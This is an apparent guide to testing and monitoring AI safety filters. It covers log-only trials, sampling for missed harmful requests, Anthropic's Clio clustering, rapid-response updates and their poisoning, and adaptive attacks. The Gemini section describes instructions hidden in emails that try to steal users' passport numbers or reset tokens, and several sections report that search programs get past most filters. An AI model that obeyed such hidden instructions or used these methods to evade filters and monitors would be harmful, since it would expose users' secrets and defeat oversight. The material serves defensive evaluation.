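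The staff also need to check that the exemption, which releases 3,810 hits a day, isn't letting many harmful requests through. If they read 300 of these hits and find nothing harmful, there could still be up to about 38 harmful requests a day among the rest, by the rule of three. A clean sample of 3,000 would lower that limit to about four. Because the staff wrote the exemption after reading the log, they should test the new list on a few more days of fresh traffic, for the same reason that Arp and colleagues keep test data separate.

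The operator starts blocking only after the log-only stage, and at first only for a small share of users. OWASP CRS's *Sampling Mode* describes a feature that applies the firewall's rules to 1% of traffic and lets the operator raise the share in steps to 100%. The feature dates from 2016, but few operators use it, partly because it is little known.

An AI service would need to adapt this method by assigning whole accounts to the blocking group. The firewall draws a new random number for each request, so with blocking set to 1%, a blocked user could resend the same text and get through 99 times out of 100. The service should also keep logging hits in the remaining traffic for comparison, whereas the firewall skips its rules there entirely. According to Microsoft, a customer's software on Azure can specify a filter configuration for each request, so it could apply the blocking version only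 to chosen accounts.

If blocking is turned on for 1% of accounts, the narrowed list will refuse about 13 requests a day, 12 of them by mistake. A week of this is enough to find a software fault or a confusing refusal message, but the list would block only about six harmful requests in that time, too few to learn much about attackers. At 10% of accounts, it would block about nine harmful requests a day.

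While the share grows, the operator compares appeals and retries. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* recommends giving users a way to report content that a filter wrongly blocked. The number of appeals will understate the number of wrongful blocks because many people give up without complaining. Someone with a harmful request can also appeal, so not every appeal indicates a wrongful block.

Retries give the operator its first direct evidence of how people respond to the list. The operator counts how often people send a similar request soon after a flag, both in the blocking group and in the log-only group, where flagged requests were still answered. If the operator assigned accounts at random, any difference beyond chance is due to the blocking. Staff still have to read the retries, because the count doesn't distinguish a programmer rephrasing a question about a stuck process from an attacker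 looking for wording that passes.

The operator also needs a quick way to stop blocking. For the firewall, OWASP CRS suggests setting the share of traffic checked to zero, which turns the rules off but leaves them installed. An AI service can return the whole list to log-only mode or, on Bedrock, only the entry causing trouble. The operator should decide in advance what would trigger this. For its own web firewall, AWS recommends an alarm for when a rule matches traffic at an abnormal rate. A blocklist needs one too, because an entry that caused no trouble in the trial could start blocking thousands of people if it became the title of a popular game.

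### What a non-blocking trial costs

AWS lists analysing false negatives (misses) among the uses of detect mode. This works if testers send prompts they already know to be harmful. On live traffic, the operator has to search the unflagged prompts for misses. A missing flag may not mean that the filter judged the prompt safe. Cloudflare stops each analysis after two seconds and uses whichever checks have finished, according to Radwan and Deschamps, so a slow check may leave no result.

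During the trial, the service also passes harmful requests to the model. In the example, the original list would have stopped 1,260 of them over two weeks. The model may refuse some of these but will probably answer others.

The list may also catch far fewer harmful requests once it starts blocking, because refusals give attackers a reason to reword. In log-only mode, the operator can see how people phrase harmful requests when they aren't trying to avoid the list, and can fix obvious gaps before anyone starts looking for them.

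The log itself can be a privacy risk. OWASP CRS describes a user whose password is also the name of a system program. The firewall would wrongly flag the password as an attack and log it in plain text at every login. Chatbot prompts can be far more sensitive, such as medical notes or a user's account of their own suicidal thoughts. In the example, 98% of the stored hits would come from harmless requests. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation limit what operators may collect and how they may store it.

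The commercial services differ in what they log. AWS's *Create your guardrail* warns that blocked content appears as plain text in Bedrock's invocation logs if the customer has enabled them. Google's logging option for Gemini models stores all prompts and answers, including those that no filter flagged. Cloudflare's production mode stores no prompt text, which is better for privacy, but staff using it could not have read the "kill a" hits or tested the narrower pattern on them. A reasonable compromise is to store only the flagged prompts, encrypt them, let a few trained people read them, and delete them soon after the trial ends.

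### Short trials and immediate blocking

Whether to hold a trial, and for how long, depends mainly on how much damage each kind of error does. If the operator in the example had blocked from the first day, the original list would have refused about 56 harmless requests for each harmful one it stopped. Skipping the trial therefore makes sense if answering one harmful request does more damage than 56 wrong refusals, which is plausible for instructions for making a nerve agent but much less so for an insult. Sending flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them reduces the damage from each wrong flag, which strengthens the case for acting on flags at once.

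A log-only trial spares users wrong refusals while staff fix the list. Staff could have found the problem with "kill a" without one, because a blocking filter can log its hits too. They can spot a faulty pattern with 4,100 hits a day within hours, so most of the trial's benefit comes early, while the harm from answering harmful requests stays the same every day. A pattern that matches once a day takes weeks to evaluate, but it also does little damage if it is wrong, unless its few hits all fall on the same group of people. For most lists, a trial of a few days followed by gradual enforcement seems better than a month of logging.

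The operator can immediately block terms that almost never occur in harmless text, such as the names of obscure toxins, and only log matches for the rest of the list. Even this limited blocking will stop some legitimate requests from toxicologists. If the operator is replacing an older filter, it can leave that one in force while the new one only logs, so the service answers no more harmful requests than it did before.

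Microsoft generally advises the opposite of ModSecurity, telling customers to start with restrictive settings and relax them later. Google Cloud's Model Armor also blocks by default. One reason for the difference may be that a new firewall can break a website people already rely on, while a new AI product has few established users to disrupt.

Microsoft's guide recommends beginning with "higher severity thresholds", but its overview describes the high setting inconsistently. The overview calls this setting the "most restrictive" but also says it flags only the most severe content, which would make it the most permissive of the three. A customer who followed the advice literally could launch with the weakest filter available, so customers should send the same test prompts through each setting before relying on the labels.

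## Finding the harmful requests a filter let through

A log-only trial leaves the invented service's ten daily misses unmarked among about 995,000 passed requests, so staff have to go looking for them.

### Reading passed requests at random

Suppose staff read 2,000 of the 995,000 passed requests, chosen at random, and find nothing harmful. By the rule of three, up to 3 in 2,000 passed requests could still be harmful, or about 1,500 a day. The filter caught 90 harmful requests, so its recall could be anywhere from about 6% to 100%.

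Finding a miss in the sample would hardly help estimate the total. If the filter let through ten harmful requests, a sample of 2,000 allowed requests would have about a 2% chance of including one. Scaling up from that one would give an estimate of roughly 500 misses. Over many repetitions the estimates would average ten, but each would be either zero or far too high.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculate how many labels a useful estimate needs. They wanted to be within 20% of the true rate with 95% confidence. If a share $p$ of passed items is harmful, that takes about

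$$n \approx \frac{96\,(1-p)}{p}$$

randomly chosen labels. At 1 harmful item in 1,000, $n$ is about 96,000. At the invented service's rate of roughly 1 in 100,000, it is about 9.6 million, or nearly ten days of traffic.

Reading a random sample works much better where harm is common. Wei and colleagues built a deliberately simple filter from ten keywords and ran it on about 1.7 million comments from news sites. It classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. Recall figures like this are rare for literal word lists. About 4.1% of the comments it passed were toxic. By the formula, labeling about 2,250 randomly chosen passed comments would be enough to estimate the filter's recall at between about 29% and 38%.

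### Reading suspicious requests first

Staff will find more misses if they concentrate on requests that look suspicious, but they then have to correct for having chosen them. In weighted sampling, each passed request $i$ has a known chance $\pi_i$ of review, and each miss that staff find counts as one divided by that chance:

$$\hat{M} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{misses found}} \frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

A miss that had a one-in-five chance of review therefore counts as five misses. Over repeated samples, the average of $\hat{M}$ equals the true number of misses, as long as every passed request has some chance of review and the reviewers label correctly.

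Suppose a second detector marks 5,000 of the passed requests as suspicious. Staff read a random 1,000 of these and find four harmful ones, which suggests 20 misses among the 5,000, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 47. They also read 1,000 of the other 990,000 requests and find none that are harmful. The estimate for the whole day is still 20, but by the rule of three, the larger group could contain up to about 2,970 misses.

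The staff again read 2,000 requests, but the upper limit on misses roughly doubled because only half of those requests came from the pile that holds 99.5% of the passed traffic. Using the second detector, they found four harmful requests that the filter had let through, when random reading would probably have found none, but this did not establish the filter's recall.

Those two aims call for dividing the reviews differently. For the most precise estimate, Wei and colleagues divide them in proportion to each pile's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels. If ten misses lay among the 990,000 unsuspicious requests, that rule would send about nine-tenths of the reviews there, and staff could read for weeks without finding one. An operator who mainly wants examples to fix should instead send most of the reviews to the suspicious requests. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) uses few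 labels to evaluate classifiers on rare categories. It relies on a finer version of weighted sampling, in which a classifier's scores help set each item's chance of review.

The second detector can be quite poor without biasing the estimate, because people label every sampled item. A weak detector only wastes some of their time. Wei and colleagues tested this on six Reddit forums, sorting the posts with a classifier trained on comments from a seventh. The classifier still reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%. They estimated that moderators had removed at most about 10% of personal attacks in the politics forum and at most 84% in the legal advice forum. These are upper limits because the researchers had to assume that every removed comment was a personal attack.

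### How Clio works

Reading the requests a filter passed also intrudes on the privacy of people who did nothing wrong, since nearly all of those requests are harmless. An operator that stores only flagged prompts to protect privacy can review passed requests only if it samples them as they arrive.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool Anthropic built that has a language model read the conversations and shows staff the patterns it finds. A model first extracts "facets" from each conversation, such as the language and a short summary of what the user wanted. Software then converts each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means sorts the summaries into a chosen number of clusters by repeatedly assigning each one to the nearest cluster centre and recalculating the centres.

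Another model reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and description. Clio arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, which staff can explore on a map coloured by language, growth or how often the safety classifiers flagged the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at $48.81 per 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices. At that rate, running Clio on the traffic that the invented service's filter passes in a day would cost just under $500.

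Clio protects private information in four ways. It instructs the model that summarizes conversations to leave private information out, and gives the same instruction to the model that describes clusters. It also discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations. Finally, a model removes any cluster whose description still contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

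When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it turns off the minimum cluster size and the final check. Small clusters matter here because a new bypass may have only a few users at first. A few authorised employees can trace the resulting clusters back to individual accounts. The published privacy results don't cover these runs.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's clustering on 19,476 synthetic conversations in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% to the correct one of 20 broad topics, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful topics, accuracy was 84%. They attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which also lowered the quality of the test conversations.

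Reviewers also checked Clio's work on 200 real conversations. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate, and their harm ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the model's. But Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged half of those conversations. Agreement may be lower on harmful conversations that the systems missed, which are the ones that matter here.

### Where Clio and the classifiers disagreed

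Anthropic looked for errors in its safety classifiers by running Clio on a random sample of Claude.ai conversations. A version of Claude gave each conversation a concern score from 1 to 5. Tamkin and colleagues then compared the average score in each cluster of conversations with the share the classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71. A cluster with high scores and few flags may contain harmful conversations the classifiers missed, and one with low scores and many flags may contain false positives.

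The comparison found that the classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and only 31% in a cluster of unconstrained roleplay on sensitive themes. These percentages don't measure recall, because some conversations in each cluster may have been within the rules. Claude may also have refused some of the requests that the classifiers missed.

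The false positives included requests for help with résumés, possibly because résumés contain so much personal information. The classifiers also flagged harmless programming questions about security and networking, conversations about choosing a profile picture, and the combat statistics of creatures in Dungeons & Dragons. A tester trying to write harmless prompts that the classifiers would flag might have thought of the security questions, but probably not the profile pictures.

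This comparison is limited because it treats the model's concern score as the correct answer. In the weighted sampling that Wei and colleagues describe, people decide whether each sampled item is harmful. If Claude and the classifiers both overlook the same disguised request, the two measures agree and the cluster looks fine. Clio is therefore better at producing leads for people to check than at measuring error rates, and Tamkin and colleagues recommend using it to produce leads.

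Clio is also poor at finding rare harm. Suppose a cluster has 99 harmless conversations with a concern score of 1 and one dangerous conversation with a score of 5. Its average score is 1.04. Tamkin and colleagues left clusters averaging below 1.75 off their chart to keep it readable, so this one wouldn't appear. They acknowledge that Clio cannot prove a harmful pattern is absent and is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

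Clio is better at finding misuse when many accounts do the same thing. It found a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords on one topic, which came from a network of automated accounts. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a filter that judged each request separately would have found no violation. In another cluster, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure to get sexual roleplay. Some of the networks Clio found used formats that would have evaded simple text matching. Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats* contrasts this approach with Anthropic's existing spam keywords and classifiers, which look for specific things.

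Anthropic has also used Clio when it expected unfamiliar behaviour, such as after its October 2024 release of a version of Claude that could operate a computer. People use new features in ways that no earlier test set includes, and clustering doesn't require staff to guess those uses in advance.

### Monitoring since 2024

Anthropic still uses the tool. The company renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to an update on *Clio* (2024), the Anthropic web page that introduced it. In a pilot that year, three outside research groups designed their own studies of Claude's users, and some of their results revealed violations of Anthropic's rules. Anthropic shared most of the results about misuse with the researchers and redacted only descriptions of how users got around its safeguards. That seems sensible, although it prevents outsiders from checking whether Anthropic has fixed those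 bypasses.

*CLIOPATRA* (2026) presents an attack meant to extract private information from Clio's output. An operator could respond by raising the minimum cluster size, but that would also hide more of the small clusters where new bypasses first appear.

A second detector can also classify a prompt by its effect on a model rather than by its topic. Piet and colleagues built one, called Active Monitoring, alongside the weekly retrained detector described earlier. Active Monitoring separates a suspected jailbreak from the harmful question attached to it, tries the jailbreak with other questions already known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers them. It needs no training or human labels.

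Active Monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks in the dataset at a false-positive rate of 1%, while the retrained detector missed 0.2%. But Active Monitoring caught some new kinds of attack that the retrained detector missed. A detector that learns from its own labels can't adapt to an attack it doesn't recognise at all.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the filter in the hypothetical service would wrongly flag about 10,000 requests a day. That is too many to block, but staff could sample from those flags as they did from the 5,000 suspicious requests. Active Monitoring looks only for wording that gets a model to answer many harmful questions, so it would miss a plainly worded harmful request that the filter let through.

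### Turning a bypass into a rule

Once staff find a bypass, they can easily block its exact wording, but this achieves little because the next person will word the request differently. Operators have to repair filters after launch, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5's in June 2026, and they usually have few examples to work from.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested a way to update a filter from a few examples of successful attacks. Their method assumes that the operator can recognise a successful attack afterwards by examining the model's answer. A language model then writes many variants of the attack, applying the same approach to other harmful subjects. The operator updates the filter using these variants and ordinary harmless requests.

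The experiment covered six published attack strategies against three language models, each with the classifier Llama Guard 2 checking its input. For each strategy, Peng and colleagues had a model attempt 1,000 variants. They then tested the updated filters on new attacks that used a familiar strategy, on unseen modifications of each strategy, and on harmless requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The training attacks and the two sets of test attacks asked for different harmful things, so a filter couldn't do well just by memorising the subjects.

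The best method was to retrain the classifier. After one example of each strategy, retraining reduced the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6% and that of the unseen versions by 93.6%. Much of the benefit came from using many variants. Across both test sets, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time without any variants and about 1.3% of the time with the full set. Using a more capable model to write the variants made less difference.

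Peng and colleagues also tested a filter similar to a blocklist. A language model wrote a regular expression for each observed attack and each variant. If the expression failed to match the attack, or matched a request from a fixed set of harmless ones, the model got feedback and could try again, for a total of up to five attempts. The filter blocked any request that matched at least one expression.

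Given one example per strategy, the expressions cut the success of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold, but they did much worse than the retrained classifier on the unseen versions. Testing only on familiar attacks would have made the two methods look more alike than they were, so an operator who updates a word list should hold back some variants from the people writing it and test the list on those.

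All five methods in the study increased refusals of harmless requests, though Peng and colleagues considered the increases acceptable. The retrained classifier had the smallest increase, but the test probably underestimated it. The researchers used WildChat for both training and testing, and they concede that the classifier may have partly adapted to that dataset. They also used a version of WildChat from which moderation software had removed inappropriate content, so the test was less likely to include harmless requests that look suspicious, which are the ones a new rule is most likely to block.

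A new rule for the invented service would have to be precise. Suppose staff write a pattern to catch the estimated 20 daily misses in the suspicious pile. Even if it catches all 20, at least half of its flags will be correct only if it wrongly flags no more than 20 of the day's 999,900 harmless requests, or 0.002%. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is that low requires testing the pattern on about 150,000 harmless requests without a false flag. Software can run the pattern over that much stored traffic quickly, and staff need to read only the matches. If the pattern passes, the operator can run it in log-only mode for a few days before it blocks anyone.

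Peng and colleagues acknowledge that responding quickly doesn't help if the first successful attack does the damage. The approach also depends on attackers using bypasses similar to those the operator or friendly researchers have already found.

### Later tests of updated filters

Later studies support updating filters on new attacks. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) found that existing guard models stopped as few as 12% of jailbreaks unlike those in their training data. Its system marks unfamiliar-looking requests and learns from them. It was stopping 100% of the tested attacks after a median of two updates, about twice as fast as LlamaGuard updated the same way. After the updates, it had an F1 score of 85% on the original kind of data, compared with 80% for LlamaGuard. This check matters because a filter can get worse at its original job as it learns to stop new attacks.

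*DARWIN* (2026) keeps generating new attacks to train against instead of waiting for users to send them. Its guard model caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe content on nine public test sets, more than any other guard model in the comparison. Those sets are fixed, though, so the figure doesn't show how well the model would do against an attacker who studies it.

Updating a filter from user traffic also creates a weakness, because attackers supply some of the training data. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) repeated the Rapid Response procedure with a newer guard model. They found that tampering with 1% of the training data could make the updated filter flag up to 100% of a chosen kind of harmless request or miss up to 96% of attacks. They also report that Anthropic uses the Rapid Response framework in its safeguards.

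The usual test on harmless requests could easily miss this kind of damage. If a tampered filter blocked every request about a subject that makes up 0.1% of harmless traffic, the overall false-positive rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points. Before releasing an update, the operator should run the old and new filters on the same requests and compare what they flag on each subject. It should also keep the old version ready to restore.

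## Testing filters against attackers who know them

Testing an updated filter on variants of last month's attacks shows how well it blocks attacks similar to past ones. An attacker who studies the updated filter will send something different. To estimate how often that will work, testers have to attack the updated version itself. The rules for doing so come largely from research on image classifiers.

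### Rules from image classifiers

Athalye and colleagues require a new adaptive attack after every change to the defence, and they compare the final attack to a model's test data. If defenders use its results to make repairs, the attack becomes part of development and no longer gives a fair estimate of how well the repaired version will work.

A weak attack can make a bad defence look good. In one study, a defence that changed how the classifier encoded colours, combined with a standard training method, seemed to keep accuracy at 80% under attack. A stronger attack cut accuracy to 30%, while the training method alone kept it at about 50%. Anyone who added the defence because of the original test would have made their classifier easier to fool than the training method alone would have.

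Another defence's accuracy fell to 32.8% when its developers attacked it, and they dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out a stronger attack that reduced accuracy to zero. They object to artificial limits on an attacker's computing power, because a defence that takes ten times longer to break is no more robust.

They also recommend counting the best attack for each input. Suppose two attacks each succeed on a different half of the inputs. Each scores 50%, so a tester who reports either score will conclude that the filter stops half of what attackers send. An attacker who tries both gets through every time. If $s_a(x_i)$ is 1 when attack $a$ succeeds on input $x_i$ and 0 when it fails, the tester should report

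$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_a s_a(x_i) \quad\text{rather than}\quad \max_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_a(x_i)$$

The left-hand figure is never smaller than the right-hand one. If a report gives only the separate success rates, the combined rate could be anywhere from the highest of them to their sum, capped at 100%.

This rule suits a chatbot, where a user can try again after a refusal. An attacker who has to send the same text to thousands of strangers may get only one chance with each. In that case, the success rate of the best single text is the better measure.

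### Gemini and instructions hidden in data

Google DeepMind tested its Gemini models against attackers who know the models' defences. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks Gemini to summarise an email or calendar invitation. A stranger has hidden an instruction in it for Gemini to send them the user's passport number, social security number or password reset token.

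The attacker controls the hidden text but not the user's request, and doesn't know the secret or the earlier conversation. The same text therefore has to work on many different people. Shi and colleagues developed their attacks on one set of invented conversations and measured success on 500 others. They tested the model alone, without the other safeguards in Google's products.

Three search programs, called Actor-Critic, Beam Search and TAP, wrote the hidden instructions by trying a version and revising it based on the model's response. Against an undefended Gemini 2.0, at least one of them succeeded on more than 70% of the conversations in every scenario. Preparing a highly successful text cost less than $10.

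Shi and colleagues then tried eight defences. Four changed Gemini's input by adding examples of attacks, putting markers around the untrusted text, paraphrasing that text, or ending the prompt with a warning not to reveal private information. The other four were filters. One measured perplexity, which is how improbable a piece of text is according to a language model. In another, Gemini checked its own answer for signs of an attack. The last two used a separate model to compare Gemini's answer either with the untrusted text or with the user's request.

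The search programs produced the texts for the static test by running against the undefended model, then ran again with each defence in place for the adaptive test. The table gives the highest success rate among the programs.

| Defence | Attacks prepared without it | Attacks prepared against it |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of attacks | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Markers around untrusted text | 75.2% | 82.4% |
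| Paraphrasing | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Gemini checks its own answer | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Filter compares answer with untrusted text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Filter compares answer with user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Six of the eight defences did worse against attacks prepared for them. The other two, the perplexity filter and the filter that compared the answer with the untrusted text, did better only because the search for prepared attacks went badly. Shi and colleagues suspect that the programs got poor guidance from the defended model about which changes were helping, as had happened with some image defences. An attacker who knows about a defence can still send the older text, so the filter with 14.8% in the right-hand column lets through at least 68.2%. The safest estimate for each defence is therefore the higher of its two figures.

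A high false-positive rate doesn't guarantee protection. When Shi and colleagues set the perplexity filter's threshold to flag 1% of harmless text, the best attack still succeeded almost every time.

The most successful filter compared Gemini's answer with the user's request and never saw the untrusted text, so the hidden instruction had no direct way to influence it. But its 3.0% result comes from a simple setting. The user asked for a summary, so the one extra action the attack needed was easy to recognise as out of place. Many more actions would be plausible if a user asked an assistant to deal with everything in their inbox. Shi and colleagues expect that the warning and some of the filters may struggle in more complex settings. Because of the cost, they compared the eight defences only against attempts to steal a passport number through a calendar invitation.

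### A retrained model that looked safer than it was

Google used successful attacks from this work to train Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues first tested the new model on 1,799 prompts containing attacks prepared against Gemini 2.0. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% to 18%.

They then ran the search programs against Gemini 2.5 itself. TAP's success rate fell from 100% on the older model to 94.6% in the calendar scenario, and from 99.8% to 53.6% in the email scenario. The training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The old prompts covered other tools and kinds of data, so the 18% and the 94.6% aren't directly comparable. But Shi and colleagues concede that without the new attacks they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

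The paper also reports that attack success fell by about 47% on average, which matches the average fall in percentage points across the three programs and two scenarios. Much of that fall comes from Beam Search, whose success rate dropped from 98.6% to zero in the calendar scenario, but an attacker would use TAP instead.

Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 cut TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario to 6.2%, compared with 10.8% for Gemini 2.0 with the warning. The layers seem to work better together, although the warning could also stop Gemini from sharing private details that the user wants it to share.

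None of the eight defences was a word list, so the success rates don't apply to blocklists. Shi and colleagues found that newer versions of Gemini were sometimes easier to attack because they followed instructions better, including the attacker's, and this probably also holds for models behind a blocklist. An operator who puts a more capable model behind an unchanged blocklist should therefore repeat the adaptive test, since the new model may understand rewordings that the old one couldn't.

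### Twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) applied adaptive attacks to twelve recent defences that other people had built against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Three of the defences relied on wording in the prompt, three on training, four on separate filters, and two on a check meant to be hidden from the attacker. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, several of whom had worked on the Gemini evaluation.

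In one study, researchers attacked each defence with the automated method they thought most likely to work, adapting it to the defence and assuming that the attacker had plenty of computing power. They also recruited people to attack many of the defences. They checked the successful attacks by hand, because an automated attacker can learn to exploit the scoring instead of beating the defence.

Reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the twelve defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. One specially trained model had a reported rate of 2%, but the automated search succeeded against it 96% of the time.

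Of the twelve, the four filters are the most similar to the systems in the earlier sections. One is Google's Model Armor, which customers can run in log-only mode. The table shows how the filters did when protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro on a benchmark of office and travel tasks. The "known attack" is a fixed text supplied with the benchmark.

| Filter | Known attack succeeded | Search succeeded | Median queries to succeed | Ordinary tasks completed |
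|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |

PIGuard looks perfect when tested only against the known attack, but the search got past it 71% of the time. With PIGuard running, the assistant also completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a filter. PromptGuard had little effect on either attackers or ordinary users.

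Even with no filter, the known attack never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, while the search succeeded in 75% of cases. A tester who used only the known attack might have decided that the model needed no protection.

More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes by attacking some of the same systems. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours people, since often hundreds of them attacked a scenario, while the search had only one run of up to 800 queries. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, one did better than the search, succeeding in 75%, and the other two did worse. Testers who can't recruit hundreds of people therefore have good reason to use software as well.

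The success rate per submission is a poor summary of such a competition. Only 0.4% of submissions succeeded against one defence protecting a version of Gemini. At that rate, there would be about an 87% chance that at least one of 500 independent submissions would succeed. Once someone finds a text that works, others can reuse it.

Raw success rates can also mislead testers about whether a filter helps. With PromptGuard switched on, a larger share of submissions succeeded on five of six models. This is probably because people with more skill or practice attempted the protected version, not because the filter helped them. Testers could prevent this imbalance by assigning attackers at random.

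### How much one attack reveals about another

Some tests use many attacks without adapting any of them to the filter. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) compared 19 published jailbreaks and 15 defences under common rules. One jailbreak succeeded on 2% of harmful requests to the model Llama 2 and 100% of those to Llama 3.1. Another succeeded on 97% and 30%, respectively. Someone who tested with only one of these jailbreaks could have ranked either model as safer, depending on which jailbreak they chose.

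A filter's average result can also hide large differences between attacks. In Luo and Han's tests, a perplexity filter cut the success of five representative attacks by an average of 19.2%. It could have nearly eliminated one attack and done nothing to the other four, or weakened each by about a fifth. An operator needs the separate figures to know which. Shi and colleagues report them for Gemini. Against the filter that compared Gemini's answer with the untrusted text, static attacks from Beam Search succeeded 0.4% of the time and those from Actor-Critic 68.2%.

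Luo and Han's most secure combination was five guard models, one of them a version of PromptGuard, plus a reminder in the prompt. It reduced the success of the five attacks by 97.4% on average. Luo and Han chose those attacks for their success on undefended models, and they acknowledge that this could miss attacks aimed at a particular defence. The result is therefore closer to the "known attack" column in the table above than to the search column.

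Luo and Han's study is more useful for deciding how many attempts to allow. As a baseline, they sent undisguised harmful requests and counted a request as successful if any attempt worked.

| Attempts allowed | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 46% | 16% | 5% |
| 15 | 83% | 56% | 22% | 5% |
| 36 | 94% | 63% | 26% | 6% |
| 80 | 98% | 67% | 27% | 9% |

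The models had no added filter and varied their answers at random, so asking again was sometimes enough. A fixed word list gives the same result each time for the same request, but an attacker can keep sending the model a request that passes. A success rate means little unless the tester also reports the number of attempts.

### A protocol for an operator

Suppose the operator of the invented service wants to test its 20 patterns together with a classifier. It freezes the patterns, the classifier and the threshold, then decides what the testers acting as attackers will know. Athalye and colleagues would give them at least the system's design, its training method and the ability to send queries. For a blocklist, that means telling them which subjects it covers and how the software normalises text, and letting them see which requests it refuses. One group of testers gets only this, while another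 also gets the list and the classifier's scores.

Both groups work on the same 200 harmful goals, using people and software. If software achieves 90, people achieve 70, and 40 of these goals are achieved by both, the combined success rate is 120 out of 200, or 60%. A person should confirm each success by reading the answer. A request that passes the filter because it is no longer harmful isn't a bypass.

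Luo and Han fixed the number of attempts because real attackers pay for queries and risk detection, but Athalye and colleagues oppose artificial limits. The operator can satisfy both by recording every attempt and reporting the share of goals achieved within 1, 10 and 100 attempts, then letting the fully informed group continue as long as it makes progress. If the service suspends accounts after repeated flags, the less informed group should face the same rule, but testers should be able to open new accounts if the public can.

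The operator also needs evidence that the attack adapted to the filter. Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs, some of which are easy to apply to filters. Attackers who know more should do at least as well as those who know less, and an attack built for this filter should do at least as well as one borrowed from elsewhere. Attacks should also succeed more often when the limits on the attacker are much looser. The Gemini filter with results of 68.2% and 14.8% would have failed the check against borrowed attacks, so the tester should improve the attack before trusting the lower figure. Running the attack with the filter switched off also helps. If the attack still fails, the model may be refusing on its own, and the test provides little evidence about the filter.

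The operator runs the same version of the filter on held-out harmless traffic and on harmless prompts that look suspicious. Luo and Han's three recommended combinations rejected between 1.2% and 8.0% of 250 harmless prompts written to be close to the boundary.

If the operator fixes a bypass that the testers found, the final attack has to come after the last fix. Adding entries to a word list is an exception. A new entry can only reduce the set of requests that pass, so no attack on the longer list can do better than the best attack on the shorter one. The operator can add entries every week without a new adaptive test, provided it doesn't claim that the list has become harder to get around. Narrowing a pattern such as "kill a", or retraining the classifier, could let new attacks through, so those changes do need a new test. Rerunning stored attacks after each change is an easy way to check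 whether the filter has become weaker, but it can badly overstate progress, as Gemini 2.5's fall from 92% to 18% shows.

Even if attacks fail on all 200 goals, the operator shouldn't use the rule of three to claim that fewer than 1.5% of future attacks will succeed, because the next attacker may find a better method. Nasr and colleagues argue that an evaluation can never prove a defence robust, only show that serious attempts to break it failed.

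### Whether attackers really know that much

Few real attackers have an operator's word list, and fewer still can see a classifier's scores. Nasr and colleagues' search program had access to the confidence scores of the filters it attacked, so its 90% success rates may overstate what an outsider could achieve with the same number of queries. Many people who send harmful requests will never study the filter. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers, but a test that assumes full knowledge of the filter doesn't measure that benefit.

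But outsiders can learn a lot from refusals. Instagram's users didn't need a copy of the restricted tags to invent hundreds of new spellings, and OpenAI's red-teamers worked out which words triggered Sora's safeguards by trying many prompts. One of the twelve defences relied on a check that attackers weren't supposed to know about. On one model, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without knowledge of the check and 95% with full knowledge. Secrecy helped, but most of the attacks didn't depend on secret information. For example, the people in the competition weren't told whether a defence was present.

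Limits on repeated attempts make probing harder. In the table of filters, the median successful search took between 21 and 46 queries when a filter was present, so a service that suspended accounts after a few flags could interrupt many searches. But an attacker can spread the attempts over several accounts, or practise on a private copy if the operator uses a publicly available guard model. A secret can also leak, as ChatGPT's instructions for DALL·E 3 did, and the operator may not find out.

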